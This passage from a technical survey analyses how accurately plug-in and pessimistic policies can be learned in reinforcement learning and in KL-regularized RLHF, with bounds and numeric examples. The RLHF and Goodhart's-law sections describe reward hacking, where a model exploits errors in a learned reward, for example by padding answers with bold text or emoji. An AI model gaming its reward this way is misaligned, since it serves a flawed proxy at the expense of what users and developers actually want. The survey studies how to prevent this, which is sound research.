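Even when estimated values are accurate to within ε, a planner who uses them to pick actions can make a slightly wrong choice at every step and lose about Hε in total. *Minimax PAC Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Munos and Kappen, 2013) explains that this loss raised the earlier bound from KH⁴/ε² for values to KH⁶/ε² for policies. The best lower bound at the time was KH²/ε².

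They closed the gap for values by proving that KH³/ε² samples are enough, up to logarithms, and that no method can succeed with fewer, even one that chooses where to sample as it goes. Their hard cases contain loops like the machine above. If the machine stops with probability 1/H, its value is about H/2 and changes about H²/4 times as fast as p. The standard error of p is about 1/√(HN), so the standard error of the value is about H^1.5/(4√N), which scales with H and N in the same way as the upper bound. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, traces the H³ factor to the same cause for objectives that penalise departures from a reference policy. An error at a pair that the trajectory revisits about H times shifts the value in the same direction each time.

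For policies, the 2013 theorem covered only very small ε. Extending it is difficult because Bernstein's inequality requires a value function that does not depend on the samples, but the planner computes V̂ from them. Agarwal and colleagues solve this problem one state at a time. To study the samples drawn at state s, they consider a modified model in which s is a dead end with a constant reward that gives it the value u. The values in this model do not depend on the samples drawn at s, so Bernstein's inequality applies to them. If u equals V̂(s), the modified model has the same values as the estimated one in every state. Nobody knows V̂(s) in advance, but a grid of about H² candidates for u is fine enough, because changing u changes every other value by at most the same amount. Covering the grid adds only a logarithm to the bound.

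Their guarantee holds for any planning algorithm, but a planner that stops within ε_opt of the best estimated values can add as much as 9Hε_opt to the loss. Reducing ε_opt takes little computation and no new samples. When H = 100, value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation repeatedly, cuts its remaining error tenfold about every 230 rounds.

The theorem of Agarwal and colleagues covers ε up to √H. *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2020) extended the rate to every ε up to H, the largest possible value. The proof requires the chosen policy to be clearly separated from its competitors, so Li, Wei and colleagues either add a tiny random amount to each reward before planning, or go through the actions in a fixed order and take the first whose estimated value is within a small random tolerance of the best. *The Plug-in Approach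 for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2024) showed that the plain plug-in policy achieves the same rate without either change.

All four results give a total of KH³/ε² for policies, up to constants and logarithms, but they apply from different sample sizes. The last two columns assume 10,000 states and a horizon of 100:

| Year | Largest ε covered | Largest ε in the example | Smallest N per pair in the example |
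|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | √(H/S) | 0.1 | 100,000,000 |
| 2019 | √H | 10 | 10,000 |
| 2020, modified planning | H | 100 | 100 |
| 2024, plain plug-in | H | 100 | 100 |

With fewer than about H samples per pair, Li and colleagues conclude, no method can guarantee a policy better than a random guess.

The later results cover cases in which the estimated model is far from accurate. With 10,000 states, ten actions in each, a horizon of 10 and ε = 1, the formula gives 1,000 samples per state-action pair, ignoring constants and logarithms. That is 100 million samples in total, while the model contains a billion transition probabilities. If a pair is equally likely to lead to any of the 10,000 states, most of its estimated probabilities will be zero. The plug-in policy can still be good because errors in the individual probabilities largely cancel when the planner averages over next states.

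The cubic growth in H becomes linear when the analyst measures accuracy as a share α of the largest possible value. Setting ε = αH gives a requirement of H/α² samples per pair, which is 40,000 for α = 0.05 and H = 100, before constants and logarithms. If the number of steps is fixed at H and the dynamics differ between steps, the analyst has to estimate separate probabilities for each step. Li and colleagues prove that the plain plug-in policy then needs KH⁴/ε² samples in total, which is also optimal.

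In the worst case, the gap shrinks like 1/√N, as these rates show. In any fixed problem with a positive margin in every state, the chance that the plug-in policy picks a wrong action in at least one state eventually falls exponentially as N grows, as it does for a single choice between two options.

### Long-run average reward

A call centre or a power grid runs indefinitely, and its operator may care about the average reward per step instead of a discounted total. As γ approaches 1, the horizon grows without limit, and so does KH³/ε² for a fixed ε. The average-reward problem can still be easy if the system recovers quickly from bad states.

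The bias function h(s) measures how much more total reward the system collects when it starts in s than it would if it received the long-run average at every step. Its span is the largest bias minus the smallest. Suppose a machine yields a reward of 1 per step when it works and nothing when it is broken, each step of repair succeeds with probability 0.2, and the machine never breaks again. The long-run average is 1 from either state, but a machine that starts broken misses five steps of reward on average, so the span is 5.

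Zurek and Chen study problems in which any state can be reached from any other under some policy, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good. With ε now standing for the loss per step, the best possible sample size is about K × span/ε². Earlier methods achieved this by solving a discounted problem with a horizon proportional to span/ε, so the analyst had to know the span. Estimating the span first does not work in general, because no method can always find it to within a constant factor from a number of samples polynomial in K and the span.

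The plug-in policy avoids choosing a horizon. The analyst estimates the transition probabilities and finds the policy with the best long-run average under them. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Zurek and Chen prove that the loss per step is at most

√((span of h* + span of ĥ* + 1)/N),

where h* is the bias function of the best policy in the true model and ĥ* is its counterpart in the estimated model. This guarantee requires the estimated model to have the same connectedness as the true one, and the planner to solve it exactly. Both requirements disappear if the analyst adds a probability of 1/N, at every step, of jumping to one fixed state.

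With this addition, the plug-in policy is optimal by two other common measures of difficulty, and the analyst doesn't need to know either one. The diameter D is the longest expected time to get from one state to another by the fastest policy. The mixing time τ is the longest it takes, under any policy, for the starting state to have little effect on the current state. The sample sizes are KD/ε² and Kτ/ε², although the second result also requires a tiny random change to the rewards.

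The bound must include the span of ĥ*. For every N above 10, Zurek and Chen construct a problem with two states and two actions in which the true span is 1, yet the plug-in policy has a fixed chance of losing at least 0.2 per step. Because the problem changes with N, the policy may still improve with more data in any one problem.

In a similar example, a prospector at camp can rest and earn 0.5 per step, or search and earn nothing, with a 1 in 1,000 chance per step of finding a mine. The mine pays 0.501 per step, but each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sending the prospector back to camp. The prospector can also leave the mine at once. The best policy at camp is to rest. The span is 1 because the mine pays 0.001 more per step than resting, for about 1,000 steps.

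Suppose the analyst draws 1,000 samples for each action. There is about a 23 per cent chance that the samples include at least one successful search but no accidental return from the mine. The mine then appears to yield 0.501 per step forever. A planner who looks only at the long-run average will accept any finite search to gain an extra 0.001 per step forever, so the plug-in policy searches. In reality, the prospector spends half the time searching without reward and earns about 0.25 per step instead of 0.5.

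A planner with a horizon of 1,000 steps would not make this mistake, because the mine could not repay the cost of the search within that time. Zurek and Chen prove that discounting with a horizon of roughly √N reduces the required sample size to about K × span²/ε², even when the span is unknown. This was the first such guarantee to depend only on the span, the accuracy and the numbers of states and actions. They left open whether any method can reach K × span/ε² without knowing the span.

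### Treating an estimated state as true

The horizon also multiplies errors when the controller knows the dynamics but not the current state. Computing the best policy in such problems is intractable in general, so it is attractive to treat an estimated state as exact. Bozkurt and colleagues bound the resulting loss, and in their bound the effect of the horizon depends on how quickly the system amplifies an error in the state estimate.

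Suppose every measurement is within r of the true state and the controller uses the latest measurement as its estimate. Let L_c be the most that a step's cost can change per unit of change in the state, and let L_P be the corresponding limit for the distribution of the next state. With k steps left, the optimal cost changes by at most M_k per unit of change in the state, where M₁ = L_c and M_k = L_c + L_P·M_(k−1). Over T steps, their bound is

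gap ≤ 2r[T·L_c + (1 + L_P)(M₁ + … + M_(T−1))].

For L_c = 1, r = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is about 8 when L_P = 0.5, because the effect of a mistake halves at each step. When L_P = 1, the bound is 2rT², or 200, which grows with the square of the horizon, as in the simple version of the simulation lemma. When L_P = 1.1, it is about 58,000, which is too large to be useful for systems that amplify small differences over many steps.

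Occasional bad measurements can dominate the bound. If a sensor is usually accurate to within r but, with probability at most q, can be off by up to R, then (1 − q)r + qR replaces r. With r = 0.01, R = 1 and q = 0.05, the bound is about six times as large as it would be if the sensor were always accurate to within 0.01. Rounding the state to a grid to make planning easier adds twice the largest rounding error to r.

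Bozkurt and colleagues also apply their result to unknown parameters, by treating θ as a constant part of the state. The bound then covers a plug-in controller that updates its estimate as it runs, and it sums the estimation errors over all steps. Each of these is the expected error after the history that makes it largest. If the sensitivities M_k stay bounded, the total remains finite however long the controller runs when the errors fall exponentially, but grows like √T when they fall like 1/√t.

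## Policies held close to a reference policy, as in language-model training

When a decision-maker chooses from a short list of actions, a small change in the estimates can make the plug-in policy switch from one action to another. Developers of language models usually prevent this by subtracting a penalty from the reward when the trained model departs from an earlier version of itself. The best policy then changes smoothly with the estimated rewards, and the loss in reward minus penalty falls like 1/n once there are enough data. The proven rate for the loss in reward alone is still the slower 1/√n.

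### Learning a reward from comparisons

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model is the policy, and it assigns a probability π(a | x) to each possible response a to a prompt x. Training starts from a reference policy π_ref, usually a version of the model already trained on example answers. People pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers estimate a reward function r from these choices and train the model to earn a high estimated reward.

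The Bradley–Terry model links the choices to the rewards. Under this model, a person prefers response a to response b with probability

1/(1 + exp(−[r(x, a) − r(x, b)])).

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50 per cent probability of being chosen, and if their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward response has a 73 per cent probability. Developers fit the reward by maximum likelihood, choosing the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. They can learn only the differences between rewards for the same prompt, which is enough because the best policy depends only on these differences.

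Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, explain why developers add a penalty. Human comparisons cover only a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so a model that pursues the estimated reward without restraint can exploit its errors, for example by filling its answers with bold text or emoji. The usual objective is therefore

J(π) = E[r(x, a)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

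KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(a | x) ln[π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)],

averaged over prompts. It is zero when the two policies agree. If the reference policy gives two responses a probability of one half each and the trained policy gives them 0.73 and 0.27, the divergence is 0.11. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, so with β = 0.1 this departure costs 0.011. Many papers use η = 1/β instead, so a large η means a weak penalty.

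### The gap as a KL divergence

The policy that maximises J has a simple formula:

π*(a | x) = π_ref(a | x) · exp(r(x, a)/β)/Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The plug-in policy π̂ follows the same formula with the estimated reward. Suppose the reference policy is indifferent between two responses and one has a reward 0.05 higher than the other. With β = 0.1, the best policy picks the better response 62 per cent of the time, whereas without a penalty it would always pick it.

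The formula also leads to an exact expression for the gap. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, a) = β · ln[π*(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)] + β · ln Z(x).

Substituting this into J(π) makes π_ref cancel. For a single prompt, what remains is

J(π) = β · ln Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero for π*. Therefore

gap = β · KL(π̂ ‖ π*).

With two responses, this gives a square law. Let p be the probability that π* assigns to the first response, and let e be the error in the estimated reward difference. The error shifts the log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], by e/β, so it shifts the probability by about p(1 − p)e/β. For a small shift Δ, the KL divergence is about Δ²/(2p(1 − p)). Multiplying by β gives

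gap ≈ p(1 − p)e²/(2β).

The table compares this with the exact gap for β = 0.1, when the true rewards are equal and the reference policy is indifferent, so that p = ½:

| Error e | Approximate gap | Exact gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0031 | 0.0030 |
| 0.10 | 0.0125 | 0.0111 |
| 0.50 | 0.3125 | 0.0653 |

The approximation works while the error is smaller than β. For larger errors, the exact gap in this example levels off at β · ln 2, or about 0.069. Because the two responses have equal rewards, the mistaken policy loses no reward, and the whole gap is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy unnecessarily. If instead the first response is truly better by 0.5 but is estimated to be worse by 0.5, the gap is 0.49, nearly the whole difference in reward.

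With more than two responses, the variance of the error across responses, weighted by π*, replaces p(1 − p)e².

The gap is roughly proportional to the square of the error in the estimated reward difference, so the standard error determines how fast the average gap shrinks as comparisons are added. When two responses have equal rewards, each Bradley–Terry comparison carries Fisher information of ¼ about their difference, so n comparisons give a standard error of 2/√n and an average gap of about 1/(2βn). With β = 0.1 and 10,000 comparisons, the standard error is 0.02 and the gap is about 0.0005.

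### When the fast rate begins

Earlier analyses of penalised objectives gave a sample size of order 1/ε² for a target accuracy ε, the same as without a penalty. Zhao and colleagues were the first to prove that order 1/ε is enough when ε is small. They also proved a lower bound proportional to the smaller of 1/(βε) and 1/ε², so the benefit disappears when ε is larger than β.

Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, found upper and lower bounds that match for both rates, up to logarithmic factors. They consider S prompts with A responses each, and n noisy rewards for responses drawn from the reference policy. Let C be the largest factor by which the best policy raises the probability of any response. The gap is of order √(SAC/n) until n reaches about SAC/β², and of order SAC/(βn) afterwards. If SAC = 1,000 and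 β = 0.1, the rate changes at about 100,000 samples, ignoring constants. Their method lowers uncertain reward estimates before computing the policy. The next section covers this approach, called pessimism.

*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) finds a similar division between strong and weak penalties when a learner collects data while acting. With K options and a strong penalty, the total loss over T rounds grows at least in proportion to (K/β) · ln T. The penalty is weak when β is below about √(K/T).

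### Using the estimates as they stand

The plug-in policy makes no allowance for uncertainty in the rewards. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, proved that it still reaches a gap of ε with order 1/ε comparisons. Their proof depends on a limit that the penalty places on every candidate policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the formula for the best policy implies that

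exp(−η) ≤ π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x) ≤ exp(η),

whatever the rewards are. Data from the reference policy therefore contain some information about every response that a candidate policy might favour. Without a penalty, the plug-in policy could put all its probability on a response that hardly appears in the data.

The proof first bounds the gap by η times the mean squared error of the estimated rewards, averaged over a policy between π̂ and π*. It then uses the limit on the ratio to replace this unknown policy with the reference policy, which adds a factor that grows exponentially in η. For the Bradley–Terry model, the resulting sample size is

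6η · exp(2η + 1) · C′ · ln(M/δ)/ε,

where M is the number of candidate reward functions and C′ measures how well the data cover the reference policy's responses. C′ is about 1 if the data come from that policy.

For M = 1,000, δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and C′ = 1, the formula gives about 119,000 comparisons when β = 1 and about 78 trillion when β = 0.1 (η = 10). The guarantee is therefore useful only when the penalty is strong relative to the range of the rewards.

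When the penalty is weak, a reward error on a rare response can cause a large loss. Suppose that all true rewards are zero, but the estimate gives a reward of 1 to a response that the reference policy produces once in 10,000 times. With β = 0.1, the plug-in policy produces it 69 per cent of the time, and the gap is 0.57. The square-law approximation gives only 0.0005, because it uses the response's probability under the reference policy. With β = 1, the plug-in policy would produce the response about once in 3,700 times.

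Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. Ji and colleagues' method avoids it, but pessimistic methods for richer models can require computationally intensive optimisation. Wu and colleagues tested the simpler plug-in policy on simulated problems with six possible responses, in which the learner collected comparisons as it went. Its accumulated loss grew at nearly the same rate as that of methods that explore uncertain responses, but ended slightly higher. These tests used η = 1, so they do not show how the plug-in policy performs with a weak penalty.

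The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent circular preferences, in which most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. Wu and colleagues also prove a 1/ε result for preferences of this kind. They define the best policy as the equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete to produce the preferred response. But the constant is larger, with the factor in front of C′ rising from about 120 to about 95,000 at η = 1.

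### Penalties over many steps

The penalty can also apply at every step of a longer task. Liu studies this in the finite Markov decision processes of the previous section, where the decision-maker now collects r(s, a) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) in each state. The gap is again β times the KL divergence from π*, now taken as an expected discounted sum over the states that the learned policy visits.

Liu assumes that the rewards are known and that the analyst estimates the transition probabilities from N samples per state-action pair. When a language model writes an answer, the transitions are known because each step only adds to the text, but developers have to estimate the reward. The results therefore describe the loss from not knowing how an environment responds, which matters for systems that act in one.

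Liu proves that the plug-in policy's gap is at most of order

min{√(H³/N), H³/(βN)},

up to logarithms, once N exceeds a minimum proportional to the horizon H. The first term is the rate for problems without a penalty. The second becomes smaller at N ≈ H³/β², when the error in the estimated values falls below β. For H = 100 and β = 1, the change comes at a million samples per pair. At 100 million, the slow rate would give 0.1 and the fast rate gives 0.01, before constants.

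Previous fast-rate guarantees for this problem grew like H⁵. A simple argument gives H⁴, because the squared error in the estimated values is of order H³/N and summing it over H steps contributes another factor of H. But, as in the problem without a penalty, the worst case cannot happen at every step. Liu splits the accumulated error into uncorrelated parts, one for each random action and one for each random transition. Their variances sum to order H³/N, which removes the extra factor of H.

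No method can do better, even one that chooses where to sample as it goes. The proof uses a choice between two machines like the one in the previous section. Their values differ by t, but the data do not reveal which machine is better. Under a penalty with an indifferent reference policy, the safest choice is to pick each with probability one half. This loses β · ln cosh(t/(2β)) compared with the best penalised policy, where cosh v is the average of e^v and e^(−v). Without a penalty, the loss is t/2. For β = 0.1:

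| Difference t | Loss without a penalty | Loss with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.003 |
| 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.012 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.181 |
| 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.431 |

For small t, the penalised loss is about t²/(8β), and for large t it approaches t/2. After N samples per pair, a difference of order √(H³/N) is still hard to detect. Substituting that difference for t gives both terms of the upper bound.

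The lower bound does not cover very strong penalties. When the penalty is that strong, the best policy hardly differs from the reference policy, which needs no data and has a gap of at most H³/(8β).

### The exact constant

For large N, Liu also finds the average gap exactly:

average gap ≈ tr(WΣ)/(2βN).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of √N times the errors in the estimated action values, which include the penalties. The matrix W gives more weight to states that the best policy visits often and to actions whose probabilities under that policy are far from 0 and 1. With two actions in a state, the weight on the squared error in their difference is the discounted number of visits times p(1 − p). The formula is therefore the two-response approximation summed over states, and W/β is the task Hessian. No method that uses N samples per pair has a smaller worst-case constant over a small neighbourhood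 of the true parameters. The same weights determine how best to divide samples between pairs, as a later section explains.

If one action is much better than another, p(1 − p) falls exponentially as the difference between them grows relative to β. The loss is therefore very small when the difference is large, as it also is without a penalty.

Liu tested the rates on the two-machine problem with H = 40. On logarithmic axes, the average slope of the gap against N was −0.53 in the slow regime and −1.01 in the fast one, close to the theoretical −½ and −1. With β = 1 and horizons from 20 to 320, the gap multiplied by N grew like H^3.02. To test whether repeated visits cause the cubic growth, Liu replaced each machine with a long chain of separate states, so that no state could recur. The exact constant then grew only like H^2.06.

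The constant also matched simulations on seven problems, including randomly generated ones and a ring of 100 states. The constants for these problems spanned four orders of magnitude, but at a million samples per pair the measured and predicted gaps agreed to within 2.1 per cent. At 10,000 samples, they differed by at most about 6 per cent.

The worst-case bound is far less precise. With its explicit constants, it applies to the two-machine problem with H = 40 only after about 11 million samples per pair, but the predicted rates appeared with far fewer. In one random problem with H = 20 and β = 0.5, the exact constant was 0.14, whereas H³/β is 16,000.

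The penalty also avoids a problem with a related method, which reweights whole trajectories by the exponential of their total reward divided by β. When transitions are random, that method favours actions that occasionally lead to a very large reward, as if the decision-maker could choose the outcome. Liu gives an example in which estimating the reweighted policy takes a number of samples of order exp(H/(2β)), or about 22,000 per pair when H/β is 20. In the same simulations, the penalised policy's average error in the chosen action's probability was below 0.1 with eight or more samples.

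### If only the reward matters

A developer might care only about the reward and use the penalty as a safeguard. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves that the gap in the penalised objective shrinks like 1/n, but its bound on the difference in expected reward between π* and π̂ shrinks only like 1/√n.

The reason is that π* maximises the penalised objective J, not the reward. A small change from π* has no first-order effect on J, but it does have one on the expected reward. Suppose one of two responses has a reward 0.1 higher than the other, the reference policy gives both equal probability, and β = 0.1. Underestimating the difference by 0.05 lowers the expected reward by 0.011 but lowers J by only 0.003. Overestimating it by 0.05 raises the expected reward by 0.009 but also increases the penalty. The effects of such errors on the reward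 partly cancel on average, but a bound that holds with high probability has to cover the unfavourable ones.

This bound compares π̂ with the best penalised policy, which earns less reward than the best policy without a penalty. Lowering β reduces that shortfall but raises the sample size at which the fast rate begins. Liu notes that with A actions and a uniform reference policy, the penalised optimum is within βH · ln A of the unpenalised one. To make this difference at most ε, β must be about ε/(H · ln A). Since this is smaller than ε, the required sample size is again of order H³/ε² per pair. For H = 100, A = 10 and ε = 0.1, β would be about 0.0004. Ignoring constants, the fast rate would then begin at about five trillion samples per pair, although 100 million are enough to reach ε at the slow rate.

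The proven bound depends on the form of the penalty too. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* also considers the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), for which it proves only a 1/√n bound, even for the penalised objective. It does not show that a faster rate is impossible.

### Stopping before the estimated reward misleads

An earlier response to unreliable rewards was to stop optimising early. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, study what happens as a policy is optimised on an imperfect substitute for the true reward. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. In their experiments, the policy starts out random and becomes more selective as a bonus for randomness shrinks. This bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, so reducing it is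 like lowering β.

The experiments varied in the size and type of simulated environment, the rewards and the discount factor. In 19.3 per cent of them, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation continued.

Their stopping rule represents each reward function as a vector with one entry per state-action pair. A policy's value is the dot product of this vector and a vector of how often the policy visits each pair. Suppose the angle between the true and substitute reward vectors is at most θ, after removing components that cannot affect the ranking of policies. A change in the visits at an angle φ to the substitute vector could then be at an angle of up to φ + θ to the true one, and if φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, the change could lower the true reward. The rule is therefore to stop when the gain in substitute reward per unit of change in the visits falls below sin θ times the length of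 the substitute vector. If θ is 30 degrees, this threshold is half the steepest possible gain.

Early stopping prevented every fall in the true reward, but it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because it stops as soon as the reward could fall under any reward function within the angle θ, even if the true reward would still rise. The loss was smaller when θ was small. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data or from a costly direct evaluation of the true reward. If the estimate is too low, early stopping may give no protection.

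## When the data do not cover the actions compared

Penalties and early stopping help because estimated rewards are least reliable for behaviour that is rare in the data. The same problem affects anyone who computes a plug-in policy from existing records, such as a hospital's treatment histories or a shop's past prices. Staff may have tried some actions thousands of times and others hardly at all, and the actions with few records often have the highest estimates.

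### A small average error and a large loss

Suppose an analyst has 1,000 trials of one option, which succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and one trial each of fifty other options, which each succeed 50 per cent of the time. A single trial gives an estimate of either 0 or 1. The chance that all fifty trials fail is less than one in 10¹⁵, so at least one of these options almost certainly has an estimated success rate of 1. The plug-in policy picks such an option and loses 0.1 in true success rate.

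The estimation error averages only about 0.036 over the 1,050 records, because most of them concern the option with the accurate estimate. With 100,000 trials of that option, the average error would fall to 0.0015, but the loss would still be 0.1. This is because the average weights each option by its share of the records, while optimisation picks the option with the highest estimate, however few records support it.

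Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) bounds its effect with an inequality. If a policy chooses no action more than C times as often as the action appears in the data, the mean squared error of the estimates over the policy's choices is at most C times that over the data. In the example, the chosen option makes up one record in 1,050, so C is 1,050 and the guarantee is useless.

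The failure can occur with only two options. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the options have true values of 1 and 0, the noise has variance 1, and the data contain a single record of the worse option. The plug-in policy then loses at least 0.075 on average, however many records there are of the better option.

If every option keeps appearing in new data, the plug-in policy eventually recovers, but this can take a very long time. Li and colleagues describe a problem in which the best option is worth 0.99 and makes up half the data. The other options succeed half the time, and each appears about half as often as the one before. For any sample size up to 2^k, where k is the number of options, some option is likely to have only one or two records, all successes. With 30 options and a million samples, the plug-in policy's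 average loss is about 0.33.

### Subtracting a confidence width

A pessimistic policy avoids this failure by lowering each estimate according to its uncertainty. If option a has n_a trials with payoffs between 0 and 1, and there are K options, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give the width

b(a) = √(ln(2K/δ)/(2n_a)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate is within its width of the truth. The pessimistic policy picks the option with the highest lower confidence bound, which is the estimate minus the width. In the example with 51 options and δ = 0.05, the width is 0.062 for the best option, which has 1,000 trials, and 1.95 for each of the others. The lower bounds are therefore about 0.54 for the best option and at most −0.95 for the rest, so the pessimistic policy picks the best one.

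The general bound takes only a few steps. Let L(π) = V(π; θ̂) − b(π) be the lower bound for policy π, and let π̃ be the policy with the highest L. If every evaluation error is within its width, then V(π̃; θ*) is at least L(π̃), which is at least L(π*). Therefore

gap ≤ V(π*; θ*) − L(π*) = b(π*) − e(π*) ≤ 2b(π*).

The pessimistic bound includes only the width at the best policy. For the plug-in policy, the two-term decomposition gives the bound b(π̂) + b(π*), which also includes the width at the policy with the highest estimate. In the example, the pessimistic bound is 0.12, while the plug-in bound is about 2, which is uninformative because no loss can exceed 1.

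The derivation also works with any other policy π in place of π*. The pessimistic policy's value is at most 2b(π) below that of π, so it is not much worse than any good policy that has enough records, even if the best policy has none.

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, express the bound through a coverage coefficient C*, which for a single choice is 1 divided by the best option's share of the data. With N records in total, and once N is at least 8C*·ln(1/δ), the gap is at most

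2√(C*·ln(2K/δ)/N)

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. For 100 options, 10,000 records and δ = 0.05, this is 0.08 if the best option makes up half the records and 0.18 if it makes up a tenth. Rashidinejad and colleagues also prove that when C* is at least 2, no method can improve on the rate √(C*/N) in the worst case.

### Directions in a linear model

An analyst who fits a linear reward model can learn about one action from records of another. How well this works depends on how much the recorded features vary in each direction. The earlier bound for the plug-in policy in this model becomes large if the features vary little in even one direction, including one that the best policy never uses.

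The pessimistic rules of Li and colleagues start from a set of parameter vectors that are consistent with the data and score each policy by its lowest value over the set. For one such rule, with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ √(8d·ln(d/δ)/n) · ‖Γ^(−1/2) φ*‖.

Here φ* is the average feature vector of the best policy's actions, and Γ is the average of the squares and products of the recorded features. In the earlier example with five parameters and 10,000 records, the plug-in bound rose from 0.30 to 3 when the variation in one direction fell from 0.2 to 0.002. If φ* has length 1 and lies in a direction where the variation is still 0.2, the pessimistic bound stays at 0.30.

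Because φ* is an average over the population, positive and negative feature values can cancel. If a feature of the best action is +1 for half the population and −1 for the other half, errors in that feature's coefficient do not affect the best policy's average value, and the bound does not require data about that coefficient.

Li and colleagues recommend a variant that limits each coordinate of the rescaled error separately instead of limiting its total length. In the example, this lowers the bound to 0.14 if Γ^(−1/2)φ* has only one non-zero entry, but leaves it at 0.30 if all five entries are equal. The bound also depends on the coordinates chosen for the features, and rotating them can change it by a factor of up to √d.

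Other analyses assume that the data cover every direction. Hu, Kallus and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Linear Optimization with Bandit Feedback*, study a planner who sees only the total travel time of each past trip, not the time on each road. They assume that past routes vary in every direction in which permitted routes can differ. If past drivers always took two roads together, for example, the planner cannot tell how long each road takes and so cannot evaluate a route that uses only one of them.

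### Coverage over many steps

In a Markov decision process, the policy also affects which states the decision-maker reaches. Let d(s, a) be the discounted share of steps at which a decision-maker following the policy is in state s and takes action a, and let μ(s, a) be that pair's share of the records. The policy's coverage coefficient is the largest ratio d(s, a)/μ(s, a) over all pairs. It equals 1 when the records match the policy's own behaviour, and it is infinite if following the policy would produce a pair that never appears in the records.

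Guarantees for plug-in methods usually require good coverage of every candidate policy, because any of them might have the highest estimated value. When there are too many states to estimate each one separately, Jiang and Xie bound the gap by a quantity of order

H²√(C·ln(M/δ)/n),

where C is the largest coverage coefficient among the candidates and M is the number of candidate policies times the number of candidate value functions. C can be enormous. If two actions lead to separate branches at each of 20 steps, there are about a million paths, and no data set can give them all a large share of the records. With a pessimistic method, the coefficient of the best policy alone replaces C. Researchers call this requirement single-policy coverage.

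Pessimistic value iteration applies the idea to a finite number of states. The analyst estimates the transition probabilities and repeatedly computes

Q(s, a) = max{0, r(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − b(s, a)},

where V(s′) is the highest Q in state s′ and b(s, a) is larger for pairs with fewer records. The policy then takes the action with the highest Q in each state. Subtracting the width at every step prevents a lucky estimate in a rare state from raising the estimated values of all the states that lead to it. The gap is at most twice the expected discounted sum of the widths along the best policy's path, which is the multi-step version of 2b(π*).

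The analysis of Rashidinejad and colleagues requires about SC*H⁵/ε² records in total for a gap of ε, where S is the number of states. According to *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), the best possible sample size for methods that estimate the transition probabilities is now settled. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) gives this size as about SCH³/ε², where C is a slightly different coefficient. For 1,000 states, a horizon H of 10, both coefficients equal to 2 and ε = 1, the requirement falls from 200 million records to 2 million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

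Chen and colleagues explain that this coefficient replaces d(s, a) with 1/S wherever d(s, a) exceeds 1/S. If the records cover every state-action pair equally, the coefficient is at most the number of actions per state. SCH³/ε² is then at most KH³/ε², where K is the number of pairs. This matches the simulator result in the earlier section on sequential decisions.

Recent work extends these guarantees to decision-makers who want to avoid bad outcomes as well as earn a high average. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, prove upper and lower bounds under single-policy coverage for a broad class of risk measures. Their upper bounds depend on the maximum slope of the utility function. This is 20 for a planner who cares only about the average of the worst 5 per cent of outcomes, but it can grow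 exponentially with the number of steps for an exponential utility.

### Whether pessimism is better

The case for pessimism depends on the best policy, or at least a good one, appearing often in the data. Suppose that, of the 50 options with a single trial, one always succeeds and the other 49 never do. The plug-in policy then picks the best option and loses nothing, while the pessimistic policy picks the option with 1,000 trials and loses 0.4.

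*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compares three rules for choosing among K options with fixed numbers of trials. The pessimistic rule subtracts a width from each estimate, the plug-in rule uses the estimates unchanged, and the optimistic rule adds the width. For all three rules, the average gap in the worst case is at most of order √(ln(K/δ)/n_min), where n_min is the smallest number of trials of any option. No rule can do better than order 1/√n_min, so all three are minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The worst case is taken over all possible true values, including those in which the option with the fewest trials is best, and pessimism does not help there.

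No rule is close to the best in every individual problem. A rule that slightly favours one of two options can still be minimax optimal up to a constant, and it makes far fewer mistakes when that option is better. Xiao and colleagues prove that, for any rule, there are problems in which another minimax-optimal rule has a much smaller gap, and that the ratio between the two gaps grows without limit as data accumulate.

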